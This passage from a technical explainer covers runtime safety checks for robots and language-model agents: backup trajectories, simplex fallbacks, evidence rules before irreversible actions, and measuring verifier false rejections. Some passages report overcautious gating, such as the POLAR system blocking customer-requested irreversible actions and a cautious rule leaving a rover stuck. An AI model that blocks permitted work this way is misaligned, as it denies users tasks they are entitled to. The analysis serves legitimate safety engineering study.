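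Switching early does have a cost, and Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, show how to bound it during operation. Let $L$ be the cost per second of deviating from the nominal trajectory. A candidate that switches at time $t_s$ loses at most

$$\bar{B} = \int_{t_s}^{t_k+T_H} L\,dt$$

compared with the best safe trajectory over the same horizon, where $t_k$ is the current time. Before the switch the robot is exactly where the planner wanted it, so that part adds nothing. The bound also lets a designer choose the switch time that minimises this cost, which need not be the latest valid one.

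### Why a few seconds of checking can protect the robot indefinitely

The safety argument is by induction over rounds. We assume that the trajectory committed in round $k$ is safe for all future time. There are then two possibilities in round $k+1$.

If some candidate is valid, the robot commits it. This new trajectory is safe for all future time because the check covers every moment up to the end of the backup segment, when the robot is in the backup set, and the backup controller keeps it there afterward. If no candidate is valid, the robot keeps the trajectory from round $k$, which was safe for all future time by assumption. Either way, the committed trajectory in round $k+1$ is safe for all future time. Since the first committed trajectory was valid, the same is true in every round.

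The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the planner, but it does depend on several other conditions. One is that the robot must begin with a valid trajectory. This is easy for a robot that starts at rest in a clear space, but harder for a system that takes over a vehicle already moving at speed.

Space that the robot has identified as safe must also stay safe. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the known safe region only grows, which is reasonable for walls but false for a road where a child may step out between parked cars. Agrawal and Panagou allow the safe region to change over time. The check must then use the region as it will be when the robot gets there, so with moving obstacles the guarantee depends on how accurately their movements are predicted.

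The robot must be able to stay in the backup set, which can depend on resources as well as geometry. Cherenson and colleagues simulated a drone without satellite navigation, whose position error grew as it flew and reset only when it reached a visual landmark. If a backup trajectory had ended away from a landmark, the drone would eventually have lost track of its position. They therefore used the areas around landmarks as the backup set, and a candidate was valid only if the error stayed within its limit until the drone reached one of these areas.

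Finally, the robot must follow the committed trajectory as the model predicts. Agrawal and Panagou leave disturbances out of their version, though the original gatekeeper handles them. This assumption can matter, as Jäger and colleagues found when they injected steering faults into a robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead always kept the robot within the limit. On the physical robot, the same rule let it stray by as much as 11 m. Looking half a second ahead still led to a few violations, and only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept every configuration within the limit.

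The fallback doesn't have to come from a proven controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), an unverified baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the advanced controller's command. The decision module checks the sequence and stores it if it passes. If the next sequence fails, or the check runs out of time, the machine carries on with the stored one. The same induction applies even if both controllers are faulty, provided the decision module never accepts an unsafe sequence. In one simulation, neural-network controllers flew 15 F-16s across a circle towards one another. Two aircraft collided without the checks, but with them all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

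Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting everything, which in a crowd would produce the freezing robot problem. They therefore also prove a transparency theorem, which guarantees that the advanced controller keeps control at every step if it always proposes recoverable commands, the baseline controller always finds a safe continuation when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence. Few real systems will meet all three conditions, so a designer also has to measure how often the baseline controller takes over unnecessarily.

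### Three ways to use the same fallback

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for gatekeeper and two related methods. One of these, model predictive shielding, builds the same kind of candidate but tries only one switch time, the next control update. It lets the planner act for one more step only if the fallback would still work after that step, and otherwise runs the fallback now. Gatekeeper would accept every proposal that model predictive shielding accepts, because it also tries that switch time.

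A backup control barrier function changes the planner's command instead of accepting or rejecting it. It simulates the fallback from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way. It then applies the command closest to the planner's that satisfies a condition of the form

$$\dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0.$$

The margin may shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, for example, a 10 m margin may shrink by at most 5 m per second, and a 1 m margin by at most 0.5 m per second. This is smoother than switching from the plan to the fallback, but the machine may end up following neither.

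In the first of two driving simulations, a robot had to travel down a hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway kept sweeping through at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot's fallback was to retreat into a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car drove along a clear highway lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the car's fallback was to change to an empty lane further over. The table gives the share of time that each method left the planner's command unchanged, averaged over five runs. This is coverage measured by time instead of by number of proposals.

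| Method | Hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The two weaker methods kept the hallway robot safe by sending it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never finished. Gatekeeper also sent the robot to the pocket on the obstacle's first pass, but then found that the robot could keep going and switch to the fallback later, and the robot reached the goal. On the highway, the two weaker methods changed lanes although the lane ahead was clear. Model predictive shielding did so because one more step straight ahead would have left the lane change blocked. Gatekeeper found that the lane change would work again at a later moment.

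Kim and colleagues attribute these interventions to judging the planner's action by whether the fallback would work soon afterwards. Trying more switch times reduces the problem, but with a short horizon or a coarse set of switch times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. Trying more switch times need not take longer. In the hallway, gatekeeper took about 11 milliseconds per check when it tried them in turn, and 1.3 milliseconds, the same as model predictive shielding, when it tried them in parallel.

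These results come from five simulated runs per scenario, and co-author Dimitra Panagou helped to develop gatekeeper. The extra freedom also has a drawback that the percentages don't show. Gatekeeper's average certified switch time was 6 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds or less for model predictive shielding. A robot halfway down the hallway may have no way back to the pocket, and its safety then depends on the obstacle moving as predicted for the rest of the crossing.

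### The speed a car can commit to

A braking example shows how the fallback limits what a machine may do even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a car can see 60 m ahead, replans every 0.5 seconds, and has braking to a stop as its fallback. To commit one more planning cycle at speed $v$, it must be able to drive for 0.5 seconds and then stop within the 60 m it can see:

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 60.$$

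The highest speed depends on the braking $a$ that the designer assumes.

| Assumed braking | Highest speed | Distance driven before braking | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 22.1 m/s (80 km/h) | 11.1 m | 48.9 m |
| 3 m/s² | 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) | 8.8 m | 51.2 m |

Caution makes the car 4.6 m/s slower all the time, including on journeys when it never has to brake. Over 10 km, this adds about two minutes.

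Overestimating the braking is much worse than underestimating it. If the designer assumes 5 m/s² but the car manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road, a car that starts braking from 22.1 m/s will still be doing 14 m/s (50 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle at 60 m. If the designer assumes 3 m/s² and the car manages 5 m/s², it stops with about 20 m to spare.

By the same equation, halving the planning cycle to 0.25 seconds raises the top speed only from 22.1 to 23.3 m/s, because the car needs most of the 60 m for braking. With the weaker brakes, the car would need to see about 93 m ahead to drive at 22.1 m/s. Time spent checking adds to the delay before braking. If the check takes another half second, the car travels for a full second before it can brake, and the top speed under strong braking drops to 20 m/s.

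### Getting back some of the lost room

Designers rarely know the exact recoverable set, so they use an estimate that should lie inside it. An estimate that is too large is dangerous, while one that is too small causes false rejections, where the fallback takes over even though the proposer was doing no harm. For example, assuming that a car can brake at only 3 m/s² can cause false rejections on a dry road. One remedy is to use the cautious figure only when the road is wet, if the car can reliably detect this.

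Jäger and colleagues do this with the curvature of the path. Before deployment, they compute a separate recoverable set for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller setting on a laptop. While the robot drives, the decision module uses only the sets for the curvatures it may meet before recovery is complete, so the limits for a hairpin bend no longer apply on a gentle stretch of path. Looking up the sets took 0.03 milliseconds on average. But safety now depends on the estimate of curvature, which the robot makes by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Using more points filters out noise but can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is.

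They also give the robot more than one fallback. A baseline controller that drives at 1 m/s can recover from more states, while one that drives at 1.5 m/s returns to the path sooner. The decision module accepts a command if either controller could recover from the next state. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.41 m from its path at takeover with only the slow controller, 0.39 m with only the fast one, and 0.44 m with both. Having both gave the proposer only about 3 cm more room than the slow controller alone, and the longer look-ahead that the physical robot needed will have reduced that gain. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, a learned controller drove an urban test track three times, needed about one intervention per run, and never strayed more than 0.41 m from its path.

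A different approach is to leave the proposer completely alone until the fallback is really needed. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify a tube of states around a trusted recovery trajectory. If the machine switches to its recovery controller at time $\tau$ from anywhere in the tube, its distance $D$ from that trajectory, measured in a suitable way, shrinks at least as fast as

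$$D(t) \le e^{-\gamma (t-\tau)}\,D(\tau).$$

If $\gamma$ were 1 per second, at most 5% of the distance would remain after three seconds. A yes-or-no test of membership does not show how quickly recovery will happen or how much error it can tolerate. The method needs an accurate model of the recovery controller but no guarantee about the proposer, which can drive at the limit of the tyres' grip, where models are least reliable. Berrueta and colleagues also enlarge the tube step by step towards the largest set from which recovery is possible. In simulated quadrotor flights the method outperformed barrier functions, and on a full-size racing car it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line in the rain.

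### A fallback that has to stay out of the way

Hobbs and colleagues describe a fixed order of priority for the requirements of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. This order was critical to the system's acceptance, though it seems odd for a collision avoidance system.

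The rule against harm is needed because a fallback can itself cause an accident. If the navigation sensors failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. It therefore doesn't activate when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Nor does it activate during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. Its recovery is always the same roll and 5g pull-up, which engineers could verify in advance and which matches what pilots learn in training.

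To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured the time left before a recovery would only just clear the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that does not count as a nuisance. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so each 1.5 seconds of waiting lost it over 1,350 feet.

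This narrow margin makes sense because false rejections can lead pilots to switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. Pilots can switch it off at any time, and can also interrupt a recovery or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm does passengers little harm but an undetected person could be injured. The aircraft system keeps control only until the flight path is clear of the ground, then returns it to the pilot.

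### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is a convenient fallback for a delivery robot or a hovering drone, because once stopped in a safe place it can usually stay there. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace as its backup set. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. A small disturbance can push either craft off its circle or orbit, so the backup controller has to keep steering it back. A circling aircraft also uses fuel, so its path must eventually lead to a runway.

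Agrawal and Panagou's simulated aircraft could not fly below 80% of their top speed. A leader followed a precomputed safe route between 24 areas that weapons could reach, and the other aircraft flew in formation with it. Their fallback was to join the leader's route, so the backup set was a moving path through safe airspace. Gatekeeper kept every aircraft out of the dangerous areas, and the computation for all three aircraft took 3.6 seconds. Full trajectory optimisation took 303 seconds. Both it and a method based on ordinary barrier functions let aircraft into the dangerous areas. The test did not consider collisions between the aircraft, which could matter when several join the same route.

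A car that stops in a live traffic lane, such as a stalled robotaxi, depends on the drivers behind it for its safety. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 m to stop. If a bend or fog hides the stopped car until the driver is closer than that, braking alone will not prevent a collision. The stopped car has therefore not reached a backup set, even though it is obeying every rule about what is in front of it.

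Mehmood and colleagues give an example of a safe sequence for a car: steer to the side of the road, then stop. The recoverable set for this sequence is smaller than braking distance alone would suggest, because the car also needs a gap in the next lane and somewhere to pull in. On a bridge or in a tunnel with no shoulder, the nearest place to pull in may be at the far end. In that case, the car needs a valid trajectory to the far end before it passes the last stopping place on the near side.

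## Demanding more evidence before irreversible actions

A car that enters a tunnel with no shoulder can no longer pull over, so it needs better information at the entrance than it needed a kilometre earlier. In Chow's rule, the loss $L$ from acting on a false belief is much larger when the system cannot undo the action. A system can therefore be right to take a reversible action but check before an irreversible one, even when it is equally unsure about both. A designer can build this into the verifier by classifying actions as reversible or irreversible in advance and requiring stronger evidence for the irreversible ones.

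Whether an action is reversible depends on what the machine itself can do. A visiting crew could replace a damaged connector, but the rover can't, so damaging one is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which classifies the actions of language-model agents, also counts an action as irreversible if undoing it would cost too much.

The lunar rover has two irreversible actions, handing over cargo and removing a module from a unit that is still powered. Removing the module ruins the connector and needs approval from Earth. The rover's other physical actions, such as driving, docking, pressing buttons, and picking up and placing items, count as reversible.

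### Three rules for acting on incomplete knowledge

The permissive rule, which allows any action unless the system knows that a precondition is false, is named after FF-Replan, the program that won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. *FF-Replan*, by Yoon, Fern and Givan, explains that the program treats every uncertain action as having one definite outcome, makes a plan, and plans again whenever the actual outcome is different. This works well if the program can recover from unexpected outcomes. In one competition problem, a car could take a route with spare tyres along it or a route without any, and a flat tyre with no spare ended the trip. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while another entrant succeeded in all 30.

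The original FF-Replan was designed for problems where the whole state is observable and only the effects of actions are uncertain. Huang and colleagues adapted its optimistic rule for choosing actions to a rover problem with uncertainty about what is on a stand, so their results test that rule and not the original program.

The most cautious rule allows an action only if the system knows that all the action's preconditions are true. Bonet and Geffner, in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, use this rule in the K-replanner, which is optimistic when it plans but not when it acts. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, apply it to an agent crossing a grid where monsters hide. When the agent smells a monster, it knows that one is in a neighboring square, but not which square. It may have to smell from several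 squares before it knows that the next one is safe to enter.

Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that optimistic planning may be a bad idea when backing up is impossible. Huang and colleagues designed asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR) for this case.

| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | No precondition known to be false | No precondition known to be false |
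| K-replanner | All preconditions known to be true | All preconditions known to be true |
| AKR | No precondition known to be false, with one unverified attempt | All preconditions known to be true |

### How AKR decides

AKR keeps a list of facts, about 360 in the rover's missions, and marks each one true, false or undecided. At the start, only surveyed facts, such as where the equipment stands, are marked true or false. The inventory record may be wrong, so the planner receives it as assumptions. Only measurements, not the record or the language model's assertions, can change an undecided fact to true or false.

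After each action, the rover uses its sensors to classify every intended effect as verified, refuted or unverified. If it places a container on a stand and then can't see the stand, the effect is unverified, and whether the container is on the stand becomes undecided, even if that was known before.

Let $\kappa$ be the current knowledge and $\text{pre}(a)$ the preconditions of action $a$, and let $\kappa \models l$ mean that the rover knows $l$ is true. AKR admits an action if

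$$\begin{cases} \text{for every } l \in \text{pre}(a),\ \kappa \not\models \neg l & \text{when } a \text{ is reversible,}\\ \text{for every } l \in \text{pre}(a),\ \kappa \models l & \text{when } a \text{ is irreversible.}\end{cases}$$

The two lines differ only in how they treat undecided facts. The rover may reach for a spare part in the slot that the record lists, since it loses only a few seconds if the slot is empty, but it may not place cargo on a stand that it hasn't read.

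When the planner proposes an irreversible action with a set $U$ of undecided preconditions, AKR looks for the cheapest set of checks that would settle all of them, which Huang and colleagues call a minimum-cost sensing cover. With $c(\sigma_i)$ as the time that check $\sigma_i$ takes, the cost of the cover at time $t$ is

$$c^*(U,t) = \min_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(\sigma_i),$$

where the checks must together reveal every fact in $U$ and each must start before its deadline. Suppose an action needs both a plate read, which takes 5.7 seconds, and Earth's approval, which takes 308.5 seconds and which the rover must request by 616.5 seconds. At 612 seconds, reading the plate first would make the request too late, so the rover has to send the request first. The cover costs 314.2 seconds. At 617 seconds no order works, and the cost is infinite.

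If a check isn't possible yet, for example because the gripper is full, AKR asks the planner to make it possible using reversible actions.

If the rover could always try reversible actions without checking the facts they rely on, it could repeat a bad guess forever. AKR therefore allows each fact at most one unverified attempt. When an attempt fails, AKR records the undecided facts the attempt relied on, and any later action that relies on them has to wait for a check.

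AKR ends in a certified hold if Earth refuses a request, if the planner proposes a request too late, or if no cover can meet its deadlines. An ordinary safe hold shows only that the software has run out of procedures. A certified hold identifies the blocked action and includes a proof that no policy of a certain class could still carry it out during the mission. The proof covers only that action, so there may be another way to reach the goal. The rover would also go into a hold if the planner made a late request for an unnecessary removal.

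### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that AKR never executes an irreversible action while one of its preconditions is false, no matter how bad the planner or the record is. This holds if the initial surveyed facts are true, sensor readings and conclusive judgments are correct, actions change only what the model lists, and nothing changes between the last reading and the action. Under these assumptions, the rover's initial knowledge is true, and each measurement either adds a true fact or marks one undecided. Its knowledge therefore stays true, and that knowledge includes the preconditions of any irreversible action it executes.

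This guarantee covers only the preconditions listed in the model. If the model omits the requirement that a stand be strong enough to hold the cargo, AKR can transfer the cargo to a stand that collapses.

The second theorem gives a lower bound on the cost of such safety. It applies to every policy that bases its decisions only on the time and the list of known facts, and that executes irreversible actions only on known preconditions. If such a policy eventually executes an irreversible action whose preconditions are currently undecided, it must settle all of them first. It can settle a fact only by sensing it or by taking an action whose measured effect reveals it. The steps it takes must therefore cover $U$ and meet every deadline. This makes them one of the candidates in the minimisation, so the policy's cost is at least the minimum.

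AKR's own covers use only sensing actions, so they reach the lower bound whenever no ordinary action could have revealed the missing facts. This was the case for 17 of the 19 covers it placed before irreversible actions on the simulated rover. The other two took 159 and 154 seconds, compared with a lower bound of 65.

A policy that acts at 99% confidence might avoid the cost of the check altogether. A system that accepts no risk could also sometimes avoid it by inferring the missing fact. For example, Bonet and Geffner's planner locates a monster by elimination, because it has already visited every other square that could explain the smell. AKR's knowledge update doesn't make such inferences, so "lower bound" here means the minimum cost of direct measurement.

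The third theorem states that AKR eventually ends with the goal verified or in a certified hold, under four conditions. The planner must find a valid plan whenever one exists, and such a plan must exist at every point. Every fact except approvals and those that telemetry reports must have a sensor without a deadline. Each action must have some minimum chance of succeeding and producing a clear measurement. Nobody can prove that a language model meets the first condition. Of the 58 rover runs with AKR, 48 reached the goal, four ended in a certified hold, and in six the planner gave up.

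### How often each rule caused harm

Huang and colleagues ran most of their trials in a simplified world, with a search program in place of the language model. They deliberately corrupted the plans and the inventory record, in some settings all of them. An action counted as hazardous if it was irreversible and had a false precondition. With accurate sensors, AKR executed no hazardous action in 21,000 trials, and neither did the K-replanner rule. The FF-Replan rule executed a hazardous action in 7.4% to 8.3% of trials as the rate of corrupted plans varied.

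The zero was expected because the simulation satisfied the assumptions of a theorem that guarantees it, so it mainly shows that the program implements the rule correctly. The FF-Replan figure is more informative, but it understates the danger. Nine of the sixteen missions were repairs that needed no irreversible action, so the rate in the other seven was probably more than twice the reported figure.

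Under the FF-Replan rule, the main cause of hazardous actions was missing or unclear evidence, rather than bad plans or bad records. Across all the settings, 2,033 trials contained a hazardous action. The rover had never measured the false precondition in 1,405 of them, and had measured it without a clear result in 616. A false record entry was responsible in only 12. Even without tampering, only 48 of 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included a check before it, because the rule gave the planner no need for one.

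AKR and the FF-Replan rule differed most clearly on a repair that required approval from Earth. In all but one of 28,000 trials, FF-Replan removed the module before Earth's reply arrived. Earth would have refused about half of these requests. AKR always waited, without needing a special rule, because approval is a precondition that only a request to Earth can verify.

AKR also executed no hazardous actions in its 58 runs on the simulated rover with the language model, though this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

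### What the extra evidence cost

Caution about every action was no safer than caution about irreversible actions alone, and it was slower. Huang and colleagues divided the time of each rover run by the time of the fastest successful run on the same mission under any rule. The median ratio was 1.10 for AKR, 1.13 for the FF-Replan rule and 1.50 for the K-replanner rule, over 27 runs each. The K-replanner rule's additional checks took only 69 seconds across its 27 runs. Most of the delay came from the moves around those checks, and its median run took 32 physical actions, compared with 24 for AKR.

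Caution can also leave the rover with no permitted action. Suppose the rover doesn't know whether its gripper is holding something. Reading a plate requires an empty gripper, and identifying a held item requires putting it down on a stand known to be free. The K-replanner rule won't let the rover put anything down until it knows the stand is free, which it can learn only by reading a plate. In the simplified world, 328 trials under this rule reached the limit on planner calls, nearly all of them in this kind of trap. An exhaustive search found no valid plan in 29 of 30 sampled states. AKR lets the rover try an unread stand, and none of its trials with accurate sensors got stuck.

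By median ratio, AKR and the FF-Replan rule were about equally fast, but AKR's median run took 991 seconds, compared with 801 for the FF-Replan rule. On the five of nine missions that involved no irreversible action on incomplete knowledge, AKR was faster or at most 6% slower. Its largest loss was on a delivery for which the record had swapped the locations of three items, which took AKR 1,177 seconds and the FF-Replan rule 412. This was the mission in which a 5.7-second plate read became a detour of over eight minutes because the gripper was full. The lower bound on sensing doesn't include such detours. A planner that read the plate before picking up the cargo would have avoided this one.

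The FF-Replan rule took no hazardous action on that delivery, so the extra 765 seconds weren't needed in those runs. AKR in effect treats the loss $L$ as unlimited, which avoids having to estimate it but means that AKR doesn't weigh the benefit of waiting against the delay. If dropping the cargo would set the mission back a day, waiting 765 seconds is worthwhile once the chance of a drop exceeds about 0.9%. If a replacement is nearby, the wait may not be worthwhile.

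A system could also refuse irreversible actions outright, however much evidence it has. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on customer-service language-model agents. People recorded in advance how well the agent could undo each tool call, and the program searched for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one. It scored the sequence by its weakest step and blocked the proposed call if the score was below 0.8. A fully trusted cancellation that lost 30% of its value in fees would score 0.7, so the program would block it even if the customer had asked for it twice.

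Blocking raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. In the retail setting, five of the six got worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, so the program may have prevented some harmful mistakes that they don't reflect. But many customers contact a shop because they want something irreversible done, and a rule that requires proof of the order number and the request could still allow that.

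### When a sensor is wrong

AKR's guarantee depends on accurate sensors rather than a reliable planner. Huang and colleagues tested this dependence by flipping sensor readings at random. AKR executed no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. Hazardous actions increase slowly because a wrong reading is dangerous only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true.

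On the simulated rover, 40 of 5,537 readings (0.72%) were wrong, well within the range that produced no hazardous actions. Most of the readings came from serial plates, which were wrong 0.57% of the time. The camera that detects whether the gripper is holding something was wrong in 3 of 64 readings, and the check that identifies a held item was wrong in one of two. The sweep used a planner and a record with no injected errors. A faulty planner would propose more bad handovers, so wrong readings would have more chances to let one through. The sweep also drew each sensor error independently, but a scratched plate or a deep shadow could produce the same wrong reading every time the rover looks.

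*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planner that uses a model's predictions to discard unpromising plans, but commits to a plan only on the basis of facts it has checked. The probability that a committed plan is infeasible is at most the sum of the error rates of those checks, even when the errors are related. Ten checks with error rates of 0.72% each give a limit of 7.2%. This is a worst case, but it shows that a plan relying on many checked facts needs better sensors than a plan relying on one to keep the same limit.

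The rover keeps its errors low partly by withholding judgment when a result is unclear. Only 41% of its judgments after removing a module and 59% after pressing a button were conclusive. Over all actions, just 0.26% of the conclusive judgments were wrong. An unclear result means the rover has to check again, but that is better than a confident mistake that could lose the cargo.

### When the label is wrong

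If a designer mistakenly labels the handover reversible, AKR treats it as the FF-Replan rule would and lets the rover try it once on an unread stand. The limit of one attempt doesn't help, because the first attempt does the damage. If the designer instead labels a reversible action irreversible, AKR behaves like the K-replanner rule for that action. The system loses time and may get stuck, but it does not become less safe.

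This asymmetry suggests treating unknown actions as irreversible, as *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) does in its registry of 536 tools that software agents can call. The registry sorts the tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects are permanent. The paper's results show that such labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the resulting 148 ratings, only 75 matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six more lenient. Labels derived from the tool makers' own descriptions differed from the draft for 118 of 481 tools. Neither comparison shows which label was right, but a gate would behave quite differently depending on which set of labels it used.

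Many of these disagreements have no single right answer, because whether an agent can undo an action depends on the state in which it acts. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled a commit in Git, the version-control program, as fully restorable, but in their tests the standard way of undoing one failed to restore everything if a merge was in progress. Reversibility also depends on what other people have done since the action. Restoring an agent's saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later edits, and people may already have read a public message by the time the agent deletes it.

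Planning theorists define an action's reversibility relative to a set of states. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it from every state in that set where the action is possible. Even when the sequence must be reasonably short, deciding whether one exists for all possible states is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A designer with a long list of actions will therefore often have to rely on judgment.

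Huang and colleagues' weaker definition counts an action as irreversible only if the rover can't undo it from any state. This matters for safety because, read literally, the definition would let AKR admit on assumption an action that the rover can undo from some states but not others. They avoid this problem for modules by splitting one action in two. Pulling a module from an unpowered unit is a reversible swap, while pulling it from a powered unit is an irreversible removal, and the rover reads the power state before every action.

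They don't make a similar split for accidents. Picking up and placing items count as reversible because the rover can undo them when they go as intended. But the rover dropped items in 10 of 196 such actions, and in five AKR runs an item ended up where no skill could retrieve it. None of these counted as hazardous actions, yet they stopped more runs than anything else. The model also assumes that a reversible action with a false precondition aborts and changes nothing. That is plausible for reaching into an empty slot, but less so for placing a container on an occupied stand, because cargo handed over onto an occupied stand always fell to the ground. A safer label would depend on an action's worst likely result as well as its intended one.

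### Beyond the simulated outpost

All the rover runs used a physics simulator, one language model and a fixed sun height. The mission clock also stopped while the model ran. In the median AKR run, the planner's calls took 744 seconds in total, a large addition to a mission of about 1,000 seconds. If the clock had kept running, several requests could have come too late, because Earth set at 925 seconds. The first theorem would still be true, but more missions would end in a hold.

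AKR's advantage over conventional software also depends on the mission. On routine deliveries, hand-written procedures took a median of 464 seconds and AKR took 1,201. On the seven missions with unexpected faults or obstacles, the original procedures completed none, while AKR completed 20 of 21 runs. After engineers saw each kind of problem, they revised one set of procedures in 39 minutes, and it then completed four of six retried missions. A second system completed all six after nearly four hours of revision.

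The acting rule itself is not specific to the Moon. It suits tasks such as a laboratory robot mixing two samples, where few steps are irreversible, sensors can verify the preconditions of those steps, and the surroundings don't change between the check and the action. It suits traffic poorly, because a gap that a car has just verified may close before the car moves. Checks can also have side effects. Qu notes that an agent may have to open a container to see what is inside, whereas AKR assumes that looking changes nothing. If opening the container would spoil its contents, the check is itself an irreversible action and needs its own evidence first.

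## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong in each direction

When a verifier rejects an action, the action never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. A false acceptance can cause a visible failure, such as a dropped cup, but a false rejection looks the same as a correct one because the robot backs away and nothing breaks either way. A team that tunes its verifier from operating logs will therefore find far more reasons to make it stricter than to relax it.

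This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a decision system on data that the system's own decisions produced. For example, a court that jails a defendant until trial never learns whether the defendant would have turned up if released. In a simulator, you can save the state at each decision, restore it later and execute the rejected action to see what would have happened. Replaying a sample of accepted actions in the same way shows how many hazards the verifier missed.

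### How WAtcher predicts and rejects hazards

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such replays on a system that controls robot arms. The proposer is a world-action model, a neural network that generates both the robot's next commands and a video of their expected result. At each decision it proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which takes about a second to execute.

Before the arm moves, the video part of the model runs again with the proposed commands held fixed. It predicts how the scene will look from each of three cameras at the end of the chunk. The verifier is a separate, much smaller network called Safe-Guard, which takes in the current images, the predicted images, the robot's position and the commands. It gives each command a risk score $r_k$ between 0 and 1. It also gives the chunk as a whole a score $r_{\text{whole}}$, because some hazards, such as a slow slip, don't show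 up in any single command. The risk of the chunk is the highest of these scores:

$$\rho = \max(r_1, \dots, r_{16}, r_{\text{whole}}).$$

If $\rho$ is 0.40 or more, Safe-Guard rejects the chunk, and the arm moves back towards the point where it began the last accepted chunk. The model then proposes a new chunk from fresh images. The robot stops after three rejections in a row.

Shan and colleagues trained Safe-Guard on chunks that they deliberately spoiled, for example by lowering the gripper into the table, and then executed to record what happened. Their main hazards are unintended contacts and dropped objects. Even a grazing touch counts as a contact, because the threshold is an average force of only 1.25 N over a 4-millisecond simulation step.

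### Estimating both error rates

In 160 simulated trials on four tasks, including hanging a mug and stacking two blocks, the model proposed about 3,850 chunks and Safe-Guard rejected 208. Shan and colleagues replayed all 208 and found that 47 would have caused a hazard and 161 were false rejections. They also replayed 400 randomly chosen accepted chunks and found two hazardous ones, a rate of 0.5%. If that rate holds for all 3,642 accepted chunks, Safe-Guard missed about 18 hazards.

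| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 47 | 161 | 208 |
| Accepted (split estimated) | 18 | 3,624 | 3,642 |
| Total | 65 | 3,785 | 3,850 |

Safe-Guard caught about 72% of the hazardous chunks (47 of 65) and rejected about 4% of the safe ones (161 of 3,785). Each false rejection caused a retreat that lasted 1.4 seconds on average, and these retreats totaled 225 seconds over all the trials.

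The 4% false-rejection rate is much more certain than the 72% share of hazards caught. Two hazards in a sample of 400 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.06% to 1.8% for the true rate. Safe-Guard could therefore have missed between 2 and 65 hazards, and caught between 42% and 96% of all hazards. Across that range, the false-rejection rate only varies from 4.2% to 4.3%, because there are so many safe chunks that a few dozen more or fewer barely change it.

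In a larger run of 400 trials, Shan and colleagues replayed all 9,936 proposals. Safe-Guard rejected 146 of the 178 hazardous ones (82%) and 520 of the 9,758 safe ones (5.3%). This run used only scenes with randomised surroundings, which made up half of the smaller run, so the two runs aren't strictly comparable. Still, 82% is well within the range consistent with the smaller sample.

The 178 hazards in the larger run came from only 105 trials, because the model often proposed a similar chunk again after a retreat. If Safe-Guard rejects three versions of the same bad chunk, that counts as three catches, so even this run contains less information than 178 independent hazards would.

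A team that can't replay everything could sample more heavily from accepted chunks with scores just below the threshold, where missed hazards are most likely, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This would usually narrow the range more than sampling the same number of replays evenly.

### What can go wrong with a replay

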